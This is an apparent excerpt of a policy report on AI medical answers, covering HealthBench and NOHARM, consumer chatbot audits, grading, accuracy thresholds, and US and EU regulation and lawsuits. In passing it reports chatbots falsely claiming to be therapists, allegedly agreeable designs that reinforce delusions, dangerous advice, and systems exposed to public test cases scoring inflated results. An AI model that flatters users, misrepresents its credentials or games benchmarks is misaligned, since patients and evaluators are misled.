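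Google then stopped showing Overviews for two of the liver searches. Variations such as "lft reference range" still produced them at first. Within hours those had stopped too, according to Storyboard18, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode. Google would not comment on individual removals. Removing Overviews one phrase at a time will have little effect, since the search-data firm Ahrefs found them on 44.1% of medical queries, as Search Engine Journal reported.

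### Whether to restrict sources or withhold answers

Agnoli and colleagues want Google to hold AI Overviews to the same standard as its ordinary health results, perhaps by having Gemini prioritise academic and government sites. They cite Strzelecki, who inferred that standard from Google's guidelines and falling traffic. Google's ordinary results do not always favour such sites. In *Uncovering the Top Nonadvertising Weight Loss Websites on Google*, which covers 432 searches, Healthline appears most often in the top five, followed by WebMD, and Mayo Clinic is fourth.

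In the audit, the link between HONcode scores and answer quality was positive but tiny, which gives little reason to expect that preferring official sites would make answers more accurate. The harm to small publishers would be more certain, because citations would go to official sites instead. A better rule would require Gemini to state only what its cited pages support. Readers could then at least check its answers, though the audit gives no evidence that the answers would be more complete.

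The researchers also urge Google to disable Overviews, or refer people to a doctor, when questions are too complex or risky. Their own figures suggest that this is not the "easy step" they call it. They classed emergencies as high risk, along with questions where a shallow answer could omit something crucial. Overviews on emergencies had the highest combined score of any group, at 62.0%, and the lowest rate of claims that physicians had warned against, at 13.0%. Much of that score came from telling people to seek care, which is what a person in an emergency needs to hear. On the questions that needed depth, the rate of such claims was 35.4%, the highest of any group.

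Hiding Overviews on every high-risk question would have removed 693 Overviews, a fifth of the total, but only about 76 of the 459 that made a claim on the physicians' lists. About 251 of the 459 appeared on medium-risk questions, where the evidence was uncertain or the reader needed a simpler explanation. A rule that hid Overviews only on high-risk questions would therefore withhold many useful answers and miss most of the bad ones.

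Basing a rule on complexity would be even harder. The team measured complexity by counting the items in the physicians' rubric, and Google has no such rubric for a new question. They also classed 78% of their questions as highly complex. Google could instead test Overviews for errors that physicians can predict and withhold only the answers that contain them. This would keep the emergency advice, which is mostly correct, but it would work only for questions physicians have already considered.

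## Tests of chatbots' medical answers

HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that the Northwestern team used in its audit of AI Overviews, has physician-written rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. Graders use a rubric to mark the answer itself, whereas Google's quality raters look mostly at who published a page. A chatbot's answer has no author to look up, and all of ChatGPT's answers come from the same publisher, whether they are good or bad. Graders therefore have to judge whether the advice is correct and complete, and what could happen to a patient who followed it.

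### Scoring one answer

According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from health questions that people often type into Google.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the grader adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points.

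Suppose someone asks what to do after forgetting last night's dose of warfarin. In the rubric below, the criterion with negative points comes from HealthBench, and the others are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to take a missed dose late and when to skip it | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Says to note the missed dose and tell the clinic | +5 | Met | Met |
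| Lists signs of bleeding or a clot that need urgent care | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Asks whether the person has missed other doses | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 12/20 = 60% | 5/20 = 25% |

Answer A rightly scores higher than Answer B. But an answer that only said "ask your pharmacist" would meet none of the criteria and score 0, which is 25 points less than Answer B, even though Answer B could cause a serious bleed. An answer that recommended only the double dose would score −40%. HealthBench includes negative scores when it averages across all conversations, and raises only the final average to zero if it is negative. A thorough model can therefore earn a good average while occasionally recommending something dangerous, so a regulator concerned about double doses would have to count them separately.

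### Scores of recent models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for the model the company released in September 2026 and some earlier ones. The Hard version of HealthBench contains 1,000 conversations that models do badly on. The Consensus version uses only 34 general criteria, which several physicians validated and which cover critical matters such as emergency referrals. The Professional version tests clinicians' questions.

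| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Omissions lower these scores as well as errors, as they did in the Northwestern audit, where AI Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. OpenAI thinks that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that further differences in score would mostly reflect quirks of the rubrics and the grading. OpenAI has an interest in that explanation because its score has hardly moved. But the Professional score rose by 13 points over the same three models, so they probably did improve in ways that the older test no longer detects.

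The scores in the table also include an adjustment for length. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so on the main test OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters, which raised its score from 56.9 to 58.3. GPT-5.5, the older model, averaged 2,313 characters and dropped from 58.4 to 56.5, losing its lead. Penalising length is reasonable, since few patients want a long answer, but Astra's 1.8-point lead is small and depends on the penalty.

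### NOHARM and severe errors

The NOHARM benchmark counts dangerous advice separately. *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026) starts from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Physicians changed details to hide the patients' identities, and specialists approved ten cases in each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants that differ in ways that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

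To build the rubrics, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, and merged the results into 4,249 options. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it counts as one level less severe.

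The team tested 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. The clinical tools performed better than the general models. Among the general models, OpenAI's performed best, even when models from Anthropic and Google did the grading.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They are the hardest errors to notice, because an answer that leaves out an urgent test looks just like one written for a case where the test wasn't needed. The exact share is uncertain, since the grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. By contrast, the rule that all three physicians must agree lowers the count of severe errors of both kinds.

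One of the cases shows an error of the rarer kind. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to go ahead with the next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to cancel or hold the dose, involve her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from Google, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

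The researchers also scored a control that recommended nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems. If a regulator blocked the best system's answers and the doctor had no one else to ask, the share of cases with potential for severe harm would rise from 2.9% to 37%. In practice the doctor would usually ask a specialist, as the Stanford doctors did, so a refusal would do less harm than these figures imply. The harm would be greatest where specialists are scarce.

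Doctors wrote these questions with the patient's history available, so the results don't apply directly to a worried person asking ChatGPT.

### Consumer chatbots under strain

In an audit published in the journal BMJ Open, researchers put 50 questions to each of five consumer chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok). They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's April 2026 summary, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to use an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

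The 50% figure is very weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The researchers collected the answers in February 2025, 14 months before publication, and the companies have since replaced those models. The researchers also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, in fields that already attract a lot of it, such as stem cells and athletic performance. The figure therefore doesn't cover everyday questions, such as how long to rest a sprained ankle. The researchers acknowledge that this design may have overstated how common bad answers are.

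Comparisons within the audit are more useful. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The rest came from closed questions, many of which had a single correct answer. Medical exam benchmarks consist of closed questions, so a chatbot can do well on them and still write a poor answer to an open-ended question such as "what should I take for this?" The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. They refused to answer only twice, so over-refusal was hardly a problem, and a few more refusals might have been appropriate for questions like these.

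Grok did worst, but how badly is unclear. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. That figure more likely counts all of Grok's problematic answers. If 29 had been highly problematic, the other four chatbots would have given only about 21 such answers between them, yet the researchers found no significant difference in quality among the five.

A study published in the Lancet in January 2026 also tested chatbots with fabricated medical claims. The most reliable chatbot accepted more than 10% of them as true and the worst accepted more than half, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That paper, too, noted that companies had since updated many of the models. A physician-led evaluation closer to ordinary use found that 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions were unsafe. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation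 Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites this evaluation as evidence that high scores on medical exams don't make a chatbot safe.

More recent evidence is more favourable, but it comes from OpenAI, which has a product to promote. For its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians and found that it missed fewer warning signs. Most doctors don't spend their days writing long replies to strangers, so this doesn't show that the model would beat them in a clinic, but it does make the 50% in the BMJ Open audit look very dated.

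OpenAI also says that the share of health responses its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is a relative figure, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, which would leave very different numbers of people with wrong information.

### Why users do worse than the chatbot alone

All of these tests give the model a prepared question. Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial to see what happens when members of the public ask the questions themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives the main results. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and assigned each person to use either a chatbot or their usual source, typically a search engine.

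| | Correct diagnosis | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full description | 95% | 56% |
| Participants using a chatbot | 34% | 44% |

The participants with chatbots did no better than those in the control group.

The chatbots had just diagnosed the same cases, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the fall from 95% to 34%. Participants often left out information the chatbot needed, and small changes in how they described or stressed a symptom led to very different advice. For example, a man might have a stiff neck and a headache that reached full force within seconds, which can mean bleeding around the brain. If he types only "bad headache since this morning, what can I take?", the chatbot might suggest paracetamol. A physician who graded that exchange without knowing about the stiff neck might well give it a decent mark.

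Better questions would have solved only part of the problem, because the chatbots recommended the wrong course of action 44% of the time even when given the full description. For a patient, whether to go to hospital matters more than the name of the disease. The chatbots in the trial, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o, date from 2024.

Users, even professionals, can also ignore good advice. In a randomised study for *First, do NOHARM*, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six specialist cases, with GPT-5.4 available through a chat window for two of the cases. Access to AI improved their plans, but many AI systems working alone still scored higher than the physicians with access. The physicians frequently left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Their plans would have scored higher, and beaten GPT-5.4's, if they had adopted every recommendation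 it made. Those who used the model sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average. Patients are unlikely to do better, because they know less about which advice matters.

A chatbot could ask for some of the details that users leave out. In The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*, the physician Robert Wachter reviewed an answer about fainting with abdominal pain, which can come from simple dehydration or a life-threatening heart rhythm. ChatGPT hadn't asked about fever, chest pain or recent travel. An OpenAI spokeswoman said newer models were better at asking follow-up questions, but the chatbot still didn't ask for the details it needed when the reporter tried again in mid-November 2025.

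By June 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers failed to ask for necessary context less often than physicians' written answers did. If that is right, the Oxford result may be out of date. Only another trial with real users could confirm that, because users may reply vaguely even when a model asks the right question.

### Who can grade a medical answer

Writing a rubric takes medical training, for example to decide that an answer about warfarin should mention bleeding. Checking whether the answer does mention it mostly takes careful reading, so a general rater could do far more with a rubric than with Google's guidelines for pages. Careful reading may not be enough when an answer meets a criterion by paraphrase or implication. Agnoli and colleagues' coders had no clinical expertise, and the team used GPT-4.1 to make all 41,180 rubric judgements.

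The case for using GPT-4.1 as a grader depends on how closely it agrees with physicians. The usual measure is macro-F1, which combines how well a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets with how well it identifies those it doesn't, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On a sample of 3,000 judgements that physicians had already made, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building clinical language models, reports almost the same result for a different grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

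These figures are at least as much a sign that doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion as a sign of AI graders' skill. Grading as well as a doctor is therefore a fairly modest standard. The figures also cover only HealthBench's general criteria. AI Overviews met 91% of those, compared with 43% of the criteria written for a single question.

NOHARM's results are more encouraging. Its graders decided whether an answer recommended a particular action, such as a blood test or a referral. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, physicians agreed with one another at 0.784 and the AI grader agreed with them at 0.804. These scores can't be compared with macro-F1, but checking for a blood test is plausibly easier, for both people and machines, than judging whether an answer hedges appropriately.

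AI graders do much worse when they have to supply the scores themselves. According to *No-Harm-Jury*, a researcher named Nasser compared the absolute scores that several language models gave and found agreement of about 0.042, where 0 means no better than chance. Each model was quite consistent with itself, so a company that used only one would think it had a reliable grader.

Even with a rubric, the choice of grader seems to affect the score. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B to grade OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and reported a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's own figure. The score was 11.6 points higher on the Hard version and 6.4 points lower on Consensus. Some of the difference may come from how each team ran the model. Still, 6.9 points is almost four times the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so a threshold means very little unless it names the grader.

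### Whose consensus counts

Physicians who write a rubric must decide what is true, which is uncontroversial for most questions. No serious medical body thinks antibiotics treat viral infections. Questions about vaccines are harder, at least in the United States, because official advice has moved away from what most specialists believe. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on autism and vaccines to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim.

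On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving answers "only from official government sources". *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026), a CBS News report by a physician and epidemiologist, reports that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong on 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, including the CDC. On the day of the launch Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

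One physician's 37 questions are only a spot check, but they show a weakness in using official sources as the reference. A chatbot that repeated the CDC's page on autism would pass any test of grounding and get full marks on a rubric based on official advice. The same answer would lose points on a rubric written by most paediatricians.

Officials can also change a government source quickly. Two days after the launch, The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that the chatbot had at first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions. It still corrected some of his other claims, and the article doesn't suggest that anyone altered its health answers. But if a regulator tied an accuracy standard to government pages, whoever controls those pages could change the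 standard.

A panel drawn from many institutions would be harder for any one interest to control. HealthBench's physicians come from 60 countries, but OpenAI runs the project and sells the model being graded. NOHARM's ratings came mainly from specialists with experience in academic medical centres, whose habits may not suit a rural clinic.

Another option is to require a chatbot to say when experts disagree. But the BMJ Open study counted it as a fault when a chatbot gave scientific and unscientific claims equal weight, so somebody would have to decide whether a dispute is real, which is again a medical judgement. The most workable rule may be to grade only the points on which several independent panels agree. NOHARM does something similar within each case by requiring three physicians to call an error severe. Some contested questions would then go ungraded, but that seems better than grading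 them according to the views of whoever is in office.

### What threshold the tests could support

A rule that chatbots must be "90% accurate" has no clear meaning on any of these tests. If it meant scoring 90% on HealthBench, it would ban every model OpenAI has reported on, including the successor to a model that wrote better answers than physicians did in OpenAI's own comparison.

A minimum score on HealthBench Consensus would be easier to defend, since its criteria cover behaviour that several physicians consider critical. All the recent OpenAI models score between 95 and 96, so they would pass a minimum of 90, but a carelessly made product might not. The rule would have to specify the grader and how the test is run, because the two Consensus scores for gpt-oss-120b, from teams that used different graders, differed by more than six points.

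The best candidate for an accuracy standard is a limit on severe errors of the kind NOHARM counts. The number of test cases determines how low a limit the test can verify. If a system makes no severe errors in *n* independent cases, its true rate of severe errors is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but variants of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. At the correlation the researchers report, between 0.5 and 0.85, the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. Even a result with no severe errors would therefore show only that the true rate was below about 1.6% to 2.6%, with the same confidence.

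So the present version of NOHARM could support a limit on severe errors of perhaps 5%, which would separate the best systems from the worst. It's too small to support a limit of one in a thousand, because showing that a system met that limit would take about 3,000 independent cases without a severe error. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so even at one question each, a severe error rate of one in a thousand would affect hundreds of thousands of people.

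Any limit also needs a comparison. A 5% rate of potentially severe errors would be unacceptable in a system that replaced a good specialist, but a large improvement for someone who would otherwise do nothing, where the rate is 37%. For consumer chatbots the obvious comparison is a search engine, as in the Oxford trial. The test would also have to include real users, because a product that was right 95% of the time in the laboratory and 34% of the time with the public would have met a threshold based on the chatbot alone. Such trials take months, and the company has usually released another model by the time the results are published. A regulator might have to test every release with a rubric and run trials with users less often.

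The questions would also have to stay secret. NOHARM published 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. It then built two systems that were deliberately exposed to the published cases, and both performed almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the other systems it evaluated showed this pattern, but none of them had to pass a legal threshold. HealthBench's conversations and rubrics are public, so a developer who needed a certain score to stay on the market could train on them.

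## Laws and enforcement actions on AI health answers

Most of the main American and European laws that affect AI health answers regulate what a company claims about its product, what it discloses, or which steps it must complete before selling a medical device. Which rules apply to a company therefore depends a great deal on how it describes its product. None of the main laws sets a maximum rate of dangerous advice or a minimum score on any test.

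| Rule | What it regulates | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Process: evidence of safety and effectiveness | Makers of software intended for diagnosis or treatment |
| US wellness policy | Claims and functions | Developers of sleep, diet and fitness products |
| California AB 489 | Claims of a medical licence | Anyone who develops or deploys AI |
| California AB 3030 | Disclosure | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices |
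| Illinois therapy law | Who may provide therapy | Anyone who offers therapy to the public |
| US consumer protection law | Deceptive or unfair conduct | Almost any company that sells to the public |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Process, including clinical evidence | Makers of software with a medical purpose |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Process, plus "appropriate" accuracy | Makers of AI devices that need outside review |

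### When software is a medical device

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The same language model could therefore be a device in a symptom checker but not in a program that drafts appointment letters. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and can require evidence that they are safe and effective before a company sells them.

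In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions a program must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation.

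The exclusion doesn't cover advice to patients. A program that gives a doctor a list of approved asthma treatments can fall outside device law, but FDA says software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is an app that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose from meals, blood sugar and planned exercise.

This distinction makes sense if a doctor would catch a wrong dose and a patient wouldn't, but FDA doesn't assume that doctors always would. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and it keeps software for urgent decisions under device law because doctors have little time to check those suggestions. For example, FDA intends to enforce device rules against a program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, but not against one that estimates a patient's future risk of it.

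The conditions also cover accuracy, which is unusual in this area of law. The information behind a recommendation should come from sources such as peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines, or from other sources that have been independently verified. FDA accepts government agencies as sources, so the CDC's rewritten page on autism might qualify.

FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency's commissioner presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote AI innovation, and that the agency didn't ask for public comment first. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), congressional critics of the previous version included the current chairman of the Senate's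 health committee, who argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions. FDA now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy doesn't cover software for patients.

### Why ChatGPT has not needed approval

Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, even though a chatbot that tells a parent what to do about a child's fever seems to be making a recommendation to a caregiver. The agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that uses generative AI, which writes text or creates images.

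Part of the explanation is intended use. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which works with users' own medical records, it said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The other part is that FDA can choose not to enforce device rules against software that meets the definition of a device, as it has for some lower-risk products. "Outside FDA's purview" therefore describes the agency's practice more accurately than its legal authority.

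Students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that OpenAI's disclaimer shouldn't determine whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device. The FDA can infer how a maker intends a product to be used from its design and from what the maker knows about its actual use. OpenAI built ChatGPT Health to explain test results and knows that people routinely ask its chatbot about their health. Martin and Peile say the FDA may regulate the product if even one of its functions is for diagnosis.

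OpenAI's publications support Martin and Peile on the facts, since the company reports how many people ask about health and tests its models' answers. But knowing about this use can't be enough by itself, because Google also knows that people type symptoms into its search engine. They distinguish ChatGPT Health from older medical websites because it tailors its answers to a user's uploaded records. That distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the case against an ordinary chatbot when the user has uploaded nothing.

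### The wellness exemption

A developer can also avoid device review by selling a wellness product. Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under *General Wellness* (2026), FDA also doesn't intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices. Products for sleep, fitness, stress and weight management can qualify. Developers may mention some chronic diseases, for example by saying that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure.

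A small difference in what a health feature does can determine whether FDA reviews it as a medical device. In 2024, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom said it didn't need to submit the feature to FDA before releasing it. FDA would probably review the feature as a device if it used the same sensor data to recommend an insulin dose.

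FDA's January 2026 revision lets some wearable products estimate blood pressure or blood sugar without a needle. The maker must validate the accuracy of any value that looks like a clinical one. The product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the usual range, but it must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

These limits give developers a reason to be vague. Suppose a watch with a built-in chatbot records a blood pressure of 190 over 125 several times in an hour. "Your blood pressure is dangerously high, so get medical help now" is much better advice than "an evaluation may be helpful", but it would take the watch out of the wellness exemption. A small developer who couldn't afford a device review would have to choose the weaker message, so FDA's rule would cause a form of over-refusal. FDA also says that the exemption doesn't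 establish that a product is safe or effective.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA has begun to consider what evidence a generative AI device would need. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any policy change.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes sorting products by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The first criterion has four levels: giving information, directing someone's action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. A chatbot that explains what cholesterol is would rank near the bottom on both criteria, while one that changed a patient's warfarin dose by itself would rank near the top.

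The FDA is also considering a test of competence modelled on medical training. A company would first test its product on reusable benchmarks of knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as with real patient questions, actors playing patients, or a trial. The Oxford trial supports including the second stage, because chatbots did much worse with real users.

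The paper doesn't set a pass mark. Lenz points out that it doesn't explain how a developer should set the requirements behind its acceptance criteria, and thinks FDA should arguably have dealt with this before discussing test methods. The agency has asked for advice on sample sizes and on whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says FDA's device centre has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

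FDA's discussion paper also doesn't settle which chatbots are devices. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington considers this a critical omission for many developers and warns that formal policy could take months or years. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later. The new paper had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published *GenAI*.

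### State laws on titles, disclosure and therapy

California has gone further than FDA in regulating general chatbots, but on a narrower subject. The governor approved California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) in October 2025. California already prohibited people from using words or letters that falsely imply a licence to practise a health profession. AB 489 extends this ban to companies that develop or deploy AI whose "advertising or functionality" uses such terms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Patel" could break the law even if the company's advertisements don't imply that it has a licence.

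California's licensing boards can seek injunctions, and each improper use of a term is a separate violation, according to AGORA's *California AB 489*, a machine-generated summary. A chatbot that calls itself a nurse in thousands of conversations could therefore commit thousands of violations. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive.

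AB 489 prohibits a chatbot from calling itself a doctor, even if its advice is correct. A chatbot that identifies itself as software could recommend a double dose of warfarin without violating the law. The law still protects patients, who may well trust a supposed doctor more. It also doesn't burden legitimate providers, because a clinic can comply by describing its chatbot honestly.

Another California law, AB 3030, has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices since January 2025. If they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, they must disclose this and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The law covers only providers' messages to patients, so it doesn't apply when someone asks ChatGPT a health question.

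Illinois has a stricter rule for mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban applies however well an AI system performs. The law could conflict with federal policy, because an FDA pilot programme lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation, and one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent.

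Martin and Peile count more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states, mostly on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. They describe the future of many of these laws as uncertain because President Trump's December 2025 executive order authorised the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome.

### European Union law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from a product's intended purpose, but it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for doctors' decision-support tools. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, so an independent body must review it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the strictest class. A chatbot sold for deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance could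 easily fall into class III.

General chatbots can avoid these rules more easily than in the United States. The regulation defines a product's intended purpose by what the manufacturer writes on the label and in the instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. A consistent statement that a product isn't for diagnosis therefore matters a great deal, whatever customers do with it. Hospitals can also build software for internal use without the outside review if they meet several conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would serve their patients well enough.

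The EU's AI Act classes medical devices as high-risk if they use AI and need an outside review. This adds duties for their developers, who must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and state accuracy figures in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for medical answers, so a developer could comply while reporting a figure that many doctors would think too low.

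None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that came into force that month postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. A general chatbot that isn't a device would still have to tell people they are talking to an AI system, but this too is a disclosure rule.

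### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. A business that sold ChatGPT's answers as consultations would clearly break this rule. It is much less clear whether the rule applies to someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash, since OpenAI invites people to ask ChatGPT health questions.

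OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as supporting medical care, not replacing it. According to Martin and Peile's summary, its suggested uses include clarifying medical concepts, understanding test results and preparing for appointments. In practice, explaining a test result is hard to separate from diagnosing. If a user uploads a blood test with very low iron and asks what it means, a useful answer has to mention anaemia.

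Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires businesses that build consumer health products with its model, Claude, to have a qualified professional review medical advice before it reaches the consumer and to disclose that they use AI. A clinic could meet the disclosure requirement with one line of text, but the review requirement would defeat the purpose of a chatbot meant to answer immediately at any hour.

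These rules can prevent some harm, but they can't replace a public standard. A company can rewrite its own policy at any time, and a patient who gets a wrong answer can't easily make the company enforce it. The policies also place much of the responsibility on customers. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want FDA to hold developers of medical devices responsible for safety and performance instead, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

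### Lawsuits and federal inquiries

American enforcement so far has relied on consumer protection law, which applies whether or not a product is a medical device. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, helped some plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names five OpenAI entities as defendants.

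Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They are Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI was "lying to Iowans" by claiming the product was safe.

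These are allegations, and the eight suits were only seven weeks old in early December. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Its reply is mainly about young users and doesn't answer the claim about medical advice in any detail.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rest on state consumer protection laws. Under such laws, a state can try to show that a company misled the public about how safe its product was. This is easier to argue from examples than a claim that the product fails a general standard of accuracy. A few conversations in which ChatGPT gave dangerous advice might help prove that a promise of safety was false, but they couldn't show how often it gives such advice or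 whether a search engine would have done better.

A victory for the states could therefore change OpenAI's marketing more than its answers, because the company could respond to a judgment about deception by promising less and adding warnings. It might also make the model safer, especially if the penalties were large. The states have succeeded with this approach before. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta, although that case concerned children's safety, not medical information.

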